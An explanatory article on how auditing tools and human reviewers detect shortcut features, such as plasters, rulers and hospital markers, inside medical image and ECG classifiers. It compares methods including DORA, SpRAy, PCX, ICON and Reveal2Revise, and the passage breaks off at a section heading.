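# Human Review of Automated Model Audits in Medicine and Other Safety-Critical Fields

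## What is being audited, and what does the human reviewer decide?

In an automated model audit, software called an auditing tool searches a trained AI model for internal features that could make it fail dangerously. A human reviewer then usually judges each feature the tool reports and decides what to do about it. Much of the material for this work comes from medicine, because a medical model can do well in testing and still give a patient the wrong answer for a reason no doctor would accept. How much of the reviewer's work a machine could take over depends on exactly what the reviewer decides, and remains an open question.

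A classifier for melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, takes a close-up photograph of a mole and returns a probability that the mole is malignant. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) ran auditing tools on such a classifier. One tool compared the network's neurons (its internal units) by how they contributed to the predictions, and found a distinct cluster that responded to sticking plasters. In the training photographs, plasters appear mostly beside benign (harmless) lesions, so a network can learn to treat a plaster as a sign that the lesion is benign. A patient with a plaster next to a melanoma may then go untreated.

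The tool can only flag these neurons as unusual. As Pahde and colleagues point out, unusual behaviour inside a model is sometimes clinically sound and merely rare, so a domain expert often has to review the flag and decide whether it matters. This is easy for a dermatologist when the flag concerns a plaster, but other flags are harder to judge.

### How an image becomes a representation

A neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers, three for each pixel, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each neuron in a layer takes numbers from the layer before, multiplies each by a weight, adds them up and applies a simple fixed rule, such as turning negative totals into zero. The result is the neuron's activation. During training, a program repeatedly feeds the network labelled images, measures the error in its outputs and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Nobody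 specifies what any single neuron should respond to.

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) defines a neural representation as a function that takes an input and returns one real number. This function is the whole computation from the image to the activation of one neuron. A high number usually means that some pattern is present. Neurons in the first layers tend to respond to edges and colours, and neurons near the output to more abstract things. Often no single neuron matches a concept neatly. Several neurons may duplicate each other, or one neuron may respond to unrelated things, so researchers also study directions, which are weighted combinations of many neurons in a layer. The word "representation" covers both single neurons and directions.

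People can find out what a representation responds to by looking at the images that activate it most. Bykov and colleagues did this for the "Siberian husky" output of a widely used image network. The pictures that activated it most showed several dogs and belonged to the class "dogsled", but pictures with snowy backgrounds also scored high.

A spurious correlation is a link between a feature and the right answer that holds in the training data but has no bearing on the task. Snow may be an example, since a husky on a beach is still a husky. A representation becomes harmful when it leads the model to decide on grounds that are wrong or dangerous for its task. Spurious correlations are the most common source of harmful representations in the medical examples.

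### What a good test score can hide

Developers normally test a model on images they held back from training. This can show that a network has merely memorised its training set, but not that it relies on a shortcut, because the held-back images come from the same collection and contain the same accidental correlations.

The plasters show how this happens. *Interpretations are Useful* (Rieger, Singh and colleagues, 2019) used 21,654 skin images from the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a public archive. Coloured plasters appeared in about half of the benign images and in none of the malignant ones. Rieger and colleagues scored their networks by AUC, the chance that a network ranks a randomly chosen cancer above a randomly chosen harmless lesion (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). A network trained on all the images and one trained without the plaster images both scored 0.93 on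 the full test set, so the ordinary test did not distinguish them.

In *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models*, Nauta, Walsh and colleagues (2021) went further and altered the images. They trained a network on the ISIC data, then cut patches out of benign photographs and pasted them beside malignant lesions, discarding any picture in which the patch covered the lesion. They also trained a second network on copies of the data in which software had painted skin over the patches. They report sensitivity, the share of cancers that the network classifies as cancer, and specificity, the share of harmless lesions that it classifies as harmless.

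| Measure and test images | Ordinary network | Network retrained without patches |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, full test set | 0.902 | 0.868 |
| Specificity, full test set | 0.750 | 0.775 |
| Sensitivity, 361 malignant images as taken | 0.886 | 0.839 |
| Sensitivity, the same images with a patch pasted in | 0.191 | 0.512 |

On the full test set, the ordinary network looks, if anything, slightly better at finding cancer than the retrained one. But when a patch is added to the image, the ordinary network misses four in five cancers. There was no such drop when Nauta and colleagues painted skin over the same spot instead, so the drop was caused by the patch itself rather than its position. The learned shortcut probably doesn't explain the whole drop. The retrained network, whose training images included no patches beside benign lesions, also lost a good deal of sensitivity, perhaps because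 a patch was unlike anything in its training data.

(Researchers do not even agree on what these objects are. Rieger and colleagues call them band-aids, Nauta and colleagues colour calibration charts. The network's arithmetic is the same either way, but a dermatologist who wants to know how often one will turn up beside a melanoma in the clinic would care a lot.)

An ordinary test can also lead a developer to pick the worse model. In *Regularizing Explanations in Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021), a network corrected to ignore the patches was less accurate than the uncorrected one on test data with patches, but more accurate on test data without them. Penzel and Denzler (2025) give a toy example in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*. A network trained only on dark cats and light dogs scored 94% on new pictures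 that followed the same colour rule, and 46% on pictures that reversed it.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found that a network could use the hospital system an X-ray came from as a shortcut, which nobody would have spotted by glancing at the images. They trained the network to detect pneumonia on chest radiographs from two American hospital systems, Mount Sinai and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia was present in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Because of this gap, ranking patients by hospital system alone reached an AUC of 0.861. The network reached 0.931 on new images from the two systems together, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within NIH, and 0.815 on images from a third system in Indiana.

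To test whether the network could have detected which hospital an image came from, Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital. It was right for 99.95% of the NIH radiographs. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, which appears at the edge of the picture, but most regions of the image were enough on their own to identify the hospital.

This shows that the information was available, and a further experiment shows that the network uses it. Zech and colleagues assembled sets of 20,000 patients, each with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%, and varied only how the cases were divided between Mount Sinai and NIH. When the rates were equal, the network's AUC was 0.739 at those two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those two hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The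 Indiana figures are rough because that set had only 39 cases of pneumonia, but the better the hospital predicted the disease, the more the ordinary test overstated the network's performance in Indiana. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* reports a similar result, with models losing half of their predictive performance on radiographs from new hospital systems.

Testing at an outside hospital therefore helps developers detect a problem, but a fall in the score doesn't identify the cause. Zech and colleagues also found that a network could distinguish images from Mount Sinai's emergency department from those taken on its wards without error. They learned why only after going through images by hand. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency images were archived with their colours inverted.

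### Model audit and case review

A person can review a medical AI at two different points. In a model audit, the person judges the model itself, for example by deciding whether it is acceptable that certain neurons respond to plasters. In case review, the person judges one output, such as the model's reading of one patient's scan.

Most of what researchers know about human oversight of AI comes from case review. Findings about radiologists and their AI assistants are relevant to model audits, but they should be applied with some care because the two tasks differ. A radiologist checking an AI's reading has the scan, can form an independent opinion, and may later learn what the patient really had. A reviewer of a flagged neuron has a set of example images and perhaps a heat map, and there may never be a later event that shows whether the verdict was right. A mistake in a model audit can also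 affect every future patient whose image contains the feature, whereas a mistake in case review harms one patient.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that accommodates both kinds of check. The framework came out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and others, and was partly a response to laws that now require oversight. It defines human oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output, and they intervene when professional judgement, set criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely and less severe. Because oversight must be deliberate, a doctor's presence in the room is not enough, and an organisation has to assign the role and train people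 for it.

Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers:

- Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do harm. A radiologist corrects an error in the AI-written report on one patient.
- Systemic oversight deals with the system's behaviour over many cases. A developer notices that performance is drifting and retrains the model.
- Compliance oversight enforces rules and contracts. A hospital's compliance officer uses patient reports to require retraining.

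Case review belongs to real-time oversight. Model audit fits best in the systemic layer, although a compliance officer might order one. The layers describe roles, so the same radiologist may override a reading in the morning and report a suspicious pattern to the developers in the afternoon. Gaube and colleagues deal mainly with real-time oversight, another sign that attention has focused on that layer.

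They also distinguish three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the last. In *handover*, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence. In *error detection*, the person notices bad outputs and decides whether to override them. In *synergy*, the person corrects the errors and leaves the good outputs alone, well enough that person and machine together do better than either would alone.

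All three apply fairly well to model audits. A reviewer might take over the representations that a tool cannot interpret (handover), or reject its false flags (error detection). Synergy would require the tool and the expert together to find more harmful representations, with fewer false alarms, than either could alone. The result is no better than the tool's own if the reviewer approves every flag, and worse if the reviewer rejects correct ones.

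### Four decisions about one flag

Reviewing a flag involves at least four decisions, which call for different knowledge and often for different people.

**Is the flag correct?** The reviewer must check that the flagged representation responds to what it seems to respond to, and that the model's answers depend on it. Bykov and colleagues' tool reported that an image network's representations for "broom" and "safe" were oddly similar. They found the reason only when they looked at the images that strongly activated both and saw watermarks. Showing that the model's answers depend on the feature requires a further test, such as pasting a patch into the image.

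Audit tools can be measured in the same way as classifiers. A tool's sensitivity is the share of harmful representations that it flags, and its specificity is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. The reviewer, however, mostly experiences the tool's positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, which falls steeply when the fault is rare. Zech and colleagues' NIH-trained network, set to catch 95% of pneumonia cases, was correct in 40% of its alarms at Mount Sinai, where the disease was common, and in 1.5% at NIH, where it was rare, although its specificity was similar at both. In an audit, if a layer had 1,000 neurons, ten of them harmful, a tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity would flag nine of the harmful neurons and 99 of the harmless ones, so only one flag in twelve would be correct.

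The dermatologist is hardest to replace when judging whether a concept matters clinically, because an engineer would struggle to tell some spurious concepts from signs of disease. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) includes a list that sorts skin-image concepts by their medical meaning. Plasters, rulers, ink marks and "white spots" count as spurious, while "white dots" and "white streaks" count as possible signs of melanoma or of another skin cancer, basal cell carcinoma.

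Some features also have a medical meaning but are still the wrong grounds for a diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues give the example of the marks that dermatologists draw on skin. *ICON decomposition* (2026) likewise reports that rulers occur more often with melanomas in ISIC's 2019 collection, so a ruler pushes the answer towards melanoma, the opposite of a plaster's effect. Zech and colleagues describe a case in which a model for collapsed lungs learns to recognise the chest tube that doctors insert as treatment. Such a model might pass tests at every hospital, since the tubes are used everywhere, and still be useless in an emergency department, where patients have no tube yet. Catching this error requires someone who knows that the tube is inserted to treat a collapsed lung.

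**Should the developers change the model?** A harmful representation is a reason to change it, but the change can also damage useful parts of the model. Pahde and colleagues warn of this risk because a network may encode a spurious feature together with a valid one. In melanoma detection, for example, colour patterns that indicate a lesion can be entangled with natural variation in skin tone. Nauta and colleagues' retraining illustrates the trade-off. It cut the damage from a pasted patch by more than half but slightly reduced sensitivity on ordinary images, and the retrained network still missed nearly half of the cancers beside a patch.

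**May anyone use it?** Reviewers can choose something between full approval and a ban. In a worked example about software that looks for bleeding in head scans, Gaube and colleagues have a radiologist override single findings, a governance committee restrict the software to certain groups of patients, and a clinical lead suspend it for the affected uses and notify the vendor. Similarly, a clinic might keep using the melanoma classifier if staff remove plasters and charts before taking the photograph.

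The person who understands a flag may have no authority to accept or reject it, or to order or refuse a change. That final say can rest with someone who has never seen the example images. Gaube and colleagues warn that badly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A dermatologist is in this position if they can label the plaster neurons as harmful but cannot get the network retrained or withdrawn.

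## How does a tool find harmful representations?

A network like the melanoma classifier has thousands of unlabelled neurons, so an auditing tool needs a rule for choosing which ones to show a reviewer. Most tools sort images or neurons by how the network uses them and flag the unusual ones. This works when the network represents a shortcut, such as a plaster, differently from the features that really distinguish one mole from another, which is often the case. But these tools can also flag harmless representations and miss harmful ones that aren't unusual. A more recent method, ICON decomposition, instead tests a list of named features suspected of being harmful.

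### Clustering the network's explanations

To show how a network uses its neurons, a tool has to measure how much each one contributed to a given answer. A common technique, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the network's score for an answer such as melanoma and works backwards. It divides the score among the neurons of the last layer according to what each contributed, then divides each neuron's share among the neurons below, and so on down to the pixels. These shares are called relevance scores. At the pixels, they form a heatmap of the parts of the picture that contributed to the answer, and in a hidden layer they show which neurons contributed. Relevance differs from activation, because a neuron may respond strongly to a plaster in the picture and still have almost no effect on the melanoma score.

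Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), a method from 2019, computes a heatmap for each image in a class, measures the distance between every pair of heatmaps and groups them using spectral clustering. It has to treat one class at a time, because otherwise the groups may simply match the classes. A small group far from the others suggests that the network reached its answer differently for those images. A person then looks for what the images in that group have in common. SpRAy revealed that photographers' watermarks influenced a network that recognised horses.

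SpRAy groups images whose heatmaps highlight roughly the same places, so it can miss features whose position varies. Pahde and colleagues tested it on a skin-cancer network after adding a black circle, like the rim of a microscope's view, to a fifth of the melanoma images. SpRAy grouped the images with the circle, but the images with rulers, which can lie anywhere and at any angle, remained scattered. The ruler images formed a group only when they clustered the relevance scores of a hidden layer, keeping each neuron's highest score anywhere in the image so that position no longer mattered.

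The hidden-layer scores make a grid, with one row for each image and one column for each neuron. A tool can compare rows to find unusual images, or columns to find unusual neurons. Two columns are similar when the network relies on both neurons for the same images. Pahde and colleagues compute the distance between every pair of columns, use the distances to place the neurons on a two-dimensional map, and look for clusters that stand apart. This is how they found the plaster neurons. On the map for melanoma, they found one cluster that responded to rulers and another that responded to a bluish tint. The map for benign keratosis, a harmless growth, also had a ruler cluster, made up of the same neurons. A reviewer who judges a neuron using evidence from one diagnosis may therefore be making a decision that affects several.

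An island can form only if several neurons respond to the same thing. Pahde and colleagues assume that they do, because large networks usually have more neurons than they need.

### How DORA compares neurons

DORA, the tool that found the watermarks behind "broom" and "safe", uses activations instead of relevance. It finds the inputs that activate each neuron most strongly, then measures how the other neurons respond to them.

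The tool can collect these inputs from real images by splitting a collection into blocks and taking the image from each block that most activates the neuron, for example 100 images from 100 blocks of 500. Using many blocks reduces the influence of a single misleading image, such as the dogsled picture that ranked first for "Siberian husky". The tool can also generate the inputs by starting from random noise and adjusting the picture step by step to raise the neuron's activation, until the picture shows a pattern that the neuron responds to.

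Write $\mu_j^i$ for the average activation of neuron $j$ on the inputs that most excite neuron $i$. For any two neurons, Bykov and colleagues form two short vectors, one for each neuron's favourite inputs:

$$r_{ij} = (\mu_i^i,\ \mu_j^i), \qquad r_{ji} = (\mu_i^j,\ \mu_j^j)$$

The Extreme-Activation distance depends on the angle between them:

$$d(i,j) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}\sqrt{1-\cos(r_{ij},\, r_{ji})}$$

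Suppose neuron A has an average activation of 8 on the inputs that activate it most and 6 on the inputs that activate neuron B most, while B averages 8 on its own inputs and 6 on A's. The vectors are (8, 6) and (6, 8), the cosine is 0.96 and the distance is 0.14. If neither neuron responds to the other's inputs, the vectors are (8, 0) and (0, 8), the cosine is 0 and the distance is 0.71. The distance reaches its maximum of 1 when the vectors point in opposite directions. In a real network, the vectors for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute" were almost parallel, and those for "Siberian husky" and "aircraft carrier" were at right angles.

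In a layer-wise version, each neuron's vector lists the average response of every neuron in the layer to the inputs that most strongly activate the neuron it represents. The distance still depends on the angle between two vectors, but the vectors now have hundreds of entries.

Once the tool has computed all the distances, it runs an ordinary outlier detector. Bykov and colleagues mostly used Local Outlier Factor, which compares how crowded the space is around a neuron with how crowded it is around the neuron's neighbours. The user chooses in advance what share of the neurons to flag. If the user sets the share at 1% in a layer of 512 neurons, the tool flags about five, whether the layer has fifty harmful neurons or none.

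A reviewer can trace a surprising distance back to the images that produced it. For instance, "zebra" and "lionfish" came out close together, and the images that excited both pointed to the black and white stripes the two animals share. However, the distance ignores inputs that suppress a neuron or excite it only moderately, and if a neuron responds to several unrelated things, the averages mix them together.

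Unlike SpRAy, DORA can audit a network without any images, because it uses artificial inputs. *Preemptively Pruning Clever-Hans Strategies in Deep Neural Networks* (Linhardt, Müller and Montavon, 2023) describes the problem this addresses. A hospital buys a network from another company and checks it with its own images. If the network learned to recognise horses by a copyright tag, and none of the buyer's images has a tag, every heatmap looks sensible and the expert approves a faulty model. Bykov and colleagues give a real case from CLIP, an image-and-text model whose training data OpenAI has not released. One of CLIP's neurons responds to Star Wars. The pictures that most activated it in ImageNet, a large public image collection, did not reveal this because ImageNet has no Star Wars pictures, but the artificial picture showed it clearly.

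Artificial inputs are harder for people to interpret than photographs, and they yield distances that agree less well with human ideas of similarity. Bykov and colleagues compared each distance with measures of how closely the class names are related in meaning. Across eight ImageNet networks, the average correlation for the layer-wise distance was 0.50 with real images and 0.40 with artificial ones.

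Linhardt and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't require detecting harmful representations. They multiply each neuron's output by $E[a^2]/(E[a^2]+\lambda)$, where $a$ is the neuron's activation on the buyer's own images and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the method suppresses neurons. A neuron that is inactive on those images gets a factor near zero, so a shortcut that doesn't appear in them loses its influence. But the method would presumably also suppress a neuron that detects a rare sign of disease if no patient in the buyer's collection had that sign.

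### What DORA found in 2022–23

Bykov and colleagues first tested DORA on anomalies they had planted. They trained a network on 200 classes of everyday images and 10 classes of handwritten digits, then checked whether outlier detectors could pick out the 10 digit outputs from the distances alone. They tried five detectors, repeated each run 100 times and measured success by AUC, which here is the chance that a digit output ranks as more anomalous than an everyday one.

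| Distance between outputs | Mean AUC over five detectors |
|---|---|
| Minkowski (total difference in activations) | 0.80 |
| Pearson correlation | 0.80 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.71 |
| Extreme-Activation, real images, pairwise | 0.90 |
| Extreme-Activation, real images, layer-wise | 0.87 |
| Extreme-Activation, artificial images, pairwise | 0.89 |
| Extreme-Activation, artificial images, layer-wise | 0.76 |

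The new distance did better on average, except in its last version, but the choice of outlier detector mattered at least as much as the choice of distance. One detector scored a perfect 1.00 with the plain Minkowski distance, while Local Outlier Factor scored only 0.67 with the best distance in the table. The test is also easy. White digits on a black background look almost nothing like photographs, whereas a plaster on skin is part of an otherwise normal picture.

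Bykov and colleagues then applied DORA to widely used networks trained on ImageNet, this time without knowing what they would find. DORA flagged about 1% of the 512 neurons in one layer of ResNet18. (The paper reports "five" outliers but lists six neurons.) The artificial pictures for one of them, neuron 154, looked like Chinese characters. To check, they stamped random Chinese characters on copies of 998 ordinary images and measured how well the neuron's activation separated the copies from the originals. The AUC was 0.94. ImageNet has no class for watermarks, so a neuron like this has probably picked up a spurious correlation.

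Six more neurons, among those closest to neuron 154, also responded to Chinese characters. None of the six is on the list of flagged neurons, so a reviewer who judged only flagged neurons would have dealt with just one of the seven. The network usually classified the artificial pictures for this group as "carton", "swab", "apron", "monitor" or "broom", which suggests that a watermark could push a photograph towards one of those classes.

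DORA flagged 13 of MobileNetV2's 1,280 neurons as outliers, and four of these showed patterns typical of Chinese characters. In DenseNet121, the results depended on the share of neurons DORA was set to flag. At 1%, it flagged ten of 1,024 neurons, including one that detected Chinese characters. Neuron 427, which responds to Latin text, was flagged only when Bykov and colleagues raised the share to 3.5%, or 35 neurons. The method provides no basis for choosing 3.5% over 1% or 10%.

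Neuron 427 matters for medicine because developers often take a network trained on ImageNet and train it further on medical images, a step known as fine-tuning. Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned DenseNet121 on a large set of chest radiographs and allowed every weight to change. The neuron's AUC for detecting Latin text dropped only from 0.84 to 0.81, and the neuron was still an outlier. The text detector therefore survived fine-tuning, but this does not show that the diagnoses depended on it. Still, radiographs often carry printed letters, and such markings can reveal an image's source. The metal tokens in Zech and colleagues' study, for example, helped a network identify a hospital.

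DORA's results were weakest for CLIP, where it flagged six of 2,048 neurons. The strongest outlier responded to plain white backgrounds, which is odd. The other five seemed to respond to rare but natural things, and Bykov and colleagues could not call them undesirable. They found a cluster of neurons for pornographic content by inspecting the map of the layer themselves, but DORA had flagged none of the neurons in that cluster.

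These are small networks by today's standards, and the paper follows up only some of the flags in detail, so the results don't give a reliable estimate of how often the flags are correct. The results do show that the method can find a real fault that nobody had specified in advance.

### Why outliers and harmful representations differ

The tool systematically flags behaviour that is rare but sound, as it did with the five CLIP neurons. If one melanoma in a hundred has an unusual form, the neurons that recognise it will be outliers, just as the plaster neurons are. A stricter threshold doesn't solve this, because it removes only the least unusual flags, and the valid melanoma neurons may be more unusual than the plaster neurons.

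Missing a harmful representation is probably more dangerous than flagging a harmless one, because reviewers get no flag to check. When a network relies on a shortcut for much of its work, the shortcut is normal behaviour, and the tool has nothing to compare it with. Bykov and colleagues state that DORA assumes undesired behaviour is not systematic.

Pahde and colleagues encountered this with two artefacts that they had inserted on purpose. They added a timestamp to 10% of the diseased images in a collection of photographs of the digestive tract. They also worked with electrocardiograms (ECGs), which record the heart's electrical activity, and added static to the first second of one channel in half of the recordings from patients with a thickened heart muscle. When every test image had a timestamp, the accuracy of one network fell from 97% to 60%. When every test recording had static, the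 ECG network wrongly detected thickened muscle in 43% of the patients without it, up from almost none.

Pahde and colleagues name both the static in ECG recordings and the timestamp in images as dominant artefacts that may not show up clearly as outlier concepts, but their detailed results are more mixed. The recordings with static formed a tight group in the middle of the map of samples, where an outlier search would miss them, but the neurons that responded to static stood apart on the map of neurons. The images with the timestamp stood out on the map of samples, while the neurons that responded to it formed a recognisable group that Pahde and colleagues don't describe as outlying.

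The likely reason is that the two maps measure different kinds of rarity. An artefact stands out among samples if few samples contain it, but static was in half of them. It stands out among neurons if only a few neurons respond to it distinctively. A shortcut can be common by one measure and rare by the other, so running both searches catches more than either alone.

Both methods miss a shortcut that is common in both senses. For this case, Pahde and colleagues use prototypical concept-based explanations (PCX), a 2024 method that describes normal behaviour as well as exceptions. The tool takes the relevance scores of a hidden layer for all samples of one class and fits a Gaussian mixture model to them, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds. The centre of each cloud is a prototype, a typical way the network arrives at that answer. Each prototype is a list of neurons with their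 average relevance. The reviewer sees a chart with a few sample images for each prototype and each important neuron.

In the ECG network, one prototype relied heavily on the neurons that responded to static. It covered 50% of the test recordings for that diagnosis, exactly the share that contained the artefact. An outlier search would have classed behaviour this common as normal.

Pahde and colleagues applied all three methods to several other artefacts, two of which occur naturally in the data:

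| Artefact | Map of samples | Map of neurons | PCX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static in ECG (inserted) | Tight group, not an outlier | Outlier | Clear prototype |
| Timestamp (inserted) | Clear outlier | Recognisable group | Clear prototype |
| Extra brightness in chest radiographs (inserted) | Clear outlier | Nothing found | Probable prototype |
| Insertion tube in images of the digestive tract (natural) | Recognisable group, not an outlier | Recognisable group, not an outlier | Clear prototype |
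| Pacemaker in chest radiographs (natural) | Clear outlier | Outlier | No clear prototype |

No single method clearly identified all five. PCX separates one strategy from another, so it can fail when a shortcut is present in all of them, as with the pacemaker. Every prototype for an enlarged heart gave high relevance to the same neuron, which seemed to respond to pacemakers and similar objects, so no single prototype represented the shortcut. The brightness artefact was hard to detect because the sample images for the neurons involved didn't make the brightness visible. Even a careful reviewer might have seen nothing wrong.

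Pahde and colleagues say that they detected every artefact they considered, but they knew what to look for. Someone who has inserted a timestamp will recognise a group of neurons that respond to timestamps, wherever it lies on the map. A reviewer without such knowledge would have to examine every ordinary group and every prototype, so the tool would do little to narrow the search.

Newer network designs make searching through neurons even harder. In the vision transformers that Pahde and colleagues audited, neurons in the last layer can have negative as well as positive activations, so a high activation does not simply mean that a pattern is present. For one transformer, the map of neurons did not show the brightness artefact, but the map of samples showed it clearly.

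### Testing a list of suspects

Developers often suspect that a network relies on particular features. They know which scanner took each picture, how old the patient was and whether there is a ruler in the frame. If they annotate a few hundred images with this information, they can test whether the network relies on any of it.

Tools usually check whether a layer contains information about a concept, such as whether a ruler is present in the image. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict the concept from the layer's activations. A concept activation vector (CAV) is a direction in the layer that represents the concept, learned from examples with and without it. But a network can contain information that it doesn't use. A probe may also succeed only because the concept is correlated with something else. If most rulers in the test images lie next to melanomas, a probe can predict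 the presence of a ruler from any layer that detects melanoma.

*ICON decomposition* (August 2026) replaces these separate tests with a joint one. It measures how much of the variation in a layer each concept explains when all the other concepts, and the correct diagnosis, compete for the same variation. The procedure has four steps:

1. The tool runs the annotated images through the network and records the activations of one layer. It puts the concepts and the correct diagnosis in a second table.
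2. It searches for a weighted mix of neurons and a weighted mix of concepts that rise and fall together as strongly as possible. It subtracts both from the tables and searches again, stopping when a new pair would add less than 1% to the total association. Statisticians know this technique as partial least squares.
3. Within each pair, it divides the explained variance among the original concepts. The concept with the largest weight goes first and receives everything it can explain, including whatever it shares with others. Each later concept receives only what it adds.
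4. It sums the shares for each concept over all the pairs. Whatever remains is the unexplained share.

If $\mathrm{Imp}(c_k)$ is the importance of concept $k$ (with the diagnosis counted as one of the concepts) and $\sigma^2$ is the unexplained share, then

$$\sum_k \mathrm{Imp}(c_k) + \sigma^2 = 1$$

in every layer, so a reviewer can follow a concept from the input to the output and compare the numbers directly.

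The third step is a convention that assigns whatever two concepts share to the stronger one. When two concepts always occur together in a set of images, no calculation on those images can show which one the network uses. The researchers chose this convention because it keeps the number of false flags down, but it may attribute the effect of a real shortcut to the diagnosis when the two are closely correlated.

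One test compared ICON with seven other methods on artificial images for which the true importance of each concept was known. Only 15 of the 100 concepts had any influence on the networks. Each method received an error score from 0 (exactly right) to 1 (completely wrong). In the two layers before the output, ICON's errors were 0.34 and 0.22, against 0.52 and 0.39 for the best competitor in each layer. ICON was clearly more accurate in these layers, but an error of 0.34 means it still misassigned a good deal of the importance. At the output, an older statistical method was slightly better than ICON. ICON's advantage was largest for irrelevant concepts that correlated with relevant ones. As the correlation rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant concepts grew by a factor of 8 to 12, while the importance ICON assigned to them barely changed.

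A test on skin images came closer to a real audit. The researchers trained ten networks on collections in which between 0 and 90% of the melanomas had a microscope rim pasted in. Across these networks, the rim's share of the total importance ICON assigned to the listed concepts and diagnoses rose from about zero to 43% at the output. The researchers also audited the clean network, trained without rims, using images in which rims and melanoma went together. However strong that link was, ICON gave the rim less than 1% in the last two layers, while the probe's figure rose to 12%. The clean network's early layers encoded the rim because it was in the picture, but its later layers filtered it out, whereas in a network that had learned the shortcut, the rim persisted to the output.

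With brain scans, nobody knew in advance what ICON should find, so the researchers needed other ways to check its results. One network identified binge drinkers from MRI scans with 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. ICON attributed the network's output mainly to the person's sex. When the researchers retrained the network on data in which sex no longer predicted drinking, accuracy fell to 53.3%, so most of the network's advantage over guessing had come from sex.

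A second network estimated people's age from their scans. Apart from age, the probe ranked employment status as the most important concept, presumably because older people are more likely to have retired. ICON attributed 77% of the variance to age and almost none to any other concept. The researchers then tested whether the network's estimate depended on the eight concepts ranked highest by either method once age was known. It depended on three of them, the same three that ICON had ranked highest after age.

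This is good evidence that ICON raises fewer false alarms than probes and CAVs, but it doesn't show that testing a list finds more harmful representations than searching for outliers, because none of the seven competitors was an outlier method like SpRAy, DORA or PCX. ICON also can't find a concept that isn't on its list. In the age network, 22% of the variance in the output remained unexplained. Some of it may come from concepts that nobody annotated, and some from listed concepts that the network encodes in a way that a linear method can't capture. ICON doesn't separate the two, so a developer who wants to know whether a shortcut accounts for any of that 22% needs tools that search without a list.

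## How is the work divided between the tool and the reviewer?

After a tool flags a possible problem, someone has to decide whether it is harmful, find the images it affects, change the model and check that the change worked. In published audits of medical models, software does most of the searching, sorting and measuring, while people decide what the findings mean and what the model should unlearn. This division probably saves a lot of labour, but most of the evidence is indirect.

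Reveal2Revise, a procedure from 2023, joins these steps into a cycle that developers can repeat. Pahde and colleagues extended it in 2025 so that software also does much of the labelling that correction methods need. They applied it to four medical collections:

- ISIC2019 has 25,331 skin images with eight diagnoses. Some show plasters, rulers, pen marks or reflections.
- HyperKvasir has 10,662 images of the digestive tract, which they divided into diseased and not diseased. Some show the insertion tube.
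- CheXpert is a large set of chest radiographs. They used 28,878 of them to train networks to detect an enlarged heart. Some show pacemakers.
- PTB-XL has 21,837 ECG recordings covering 23 heart conditions.

### One artefact through the cycle

Pahde and colleagues added a black microscope rim to a fifth of the melanoma images, so they knew exactly which images contained it. A ResNet50 (a widely used network design) trained on the altered collection classified 87% of ordinary test images correctly. When every test image had a rim, it classified only 28% correctly and mistook 85% of the non-melanoma lesions for melanoma.

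An audit of this network would divide the work roughly as follows:

| Step | What the software does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Find suspects | Groups images or neurons and shows examples | Choose the search method |
| Validate them | Nothing further | Decide whether the shared feature is a valid sign or an artefact |
| Model the artefact | Fits a CAV | Supply the first examples and choose the layer |
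| Rank the data | Gives every image a bias score | Nothing |
| Correct the labels | Puts the highest-scoring images first and refits the CAV | Look at these images and correct their labels |
| Locate the artefact | Draws a heatmap or mask | Check that it makes sense |
| Revise the model | Retrains or edits the network | Choose what to unlearn and by which method |
| Re-test | Measures accuracy with and without the artefact | Decide whether the result is good enough |

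SpRAy found one group of images with the rim and a second group with a different kind of black circle. A person then has to look at both groups and decide whether a black circle is relevant to the diagnosis. Pahde and colleagues recommend that model developers and domain experts do this together. The review can then draw on the developer's knowledge of what the grouping measures and the dermatologist's knowledge of what melanoma looks like.

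The images in the group serve as the first examples of the artefact. To build a CAV from them, the software takes each image and records the highest activation of every neuron in one layer of the network. It then trains a linear classifier to separate images with the rim from those without. The CAV is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary.

The software can now score any image $x$ for the presence of the rim. If $a(x)$ is the list of activations and $h$ is the CAV, the bias score is

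$$s_{\text{bias}}(x) = h^{\top} a(x)$$

The software multiplies each neuron's activation by that neuron's weight in the concept activation vector (CAV) and adds the results to get the image's score. Suppose a layer had only two neurons, with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. An image that activates them at 5 and 2 would score 5.2, and one that activates them at 1 and 0 would score 0.8.

The software ranks all images without an artefact label and shows the reviewer the highest-scoring ones. The reviewer corrects any wrong labels, and the software fits a new CAV to the corrected set. These steps repeat until the labels stop changing. A variant ranks images by relevance scores instead of activations, which makes the ranking specific to one diagnosis. This helps when a feature is an artefact for one disease but a valid sign of another.

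### How good is the ranking?

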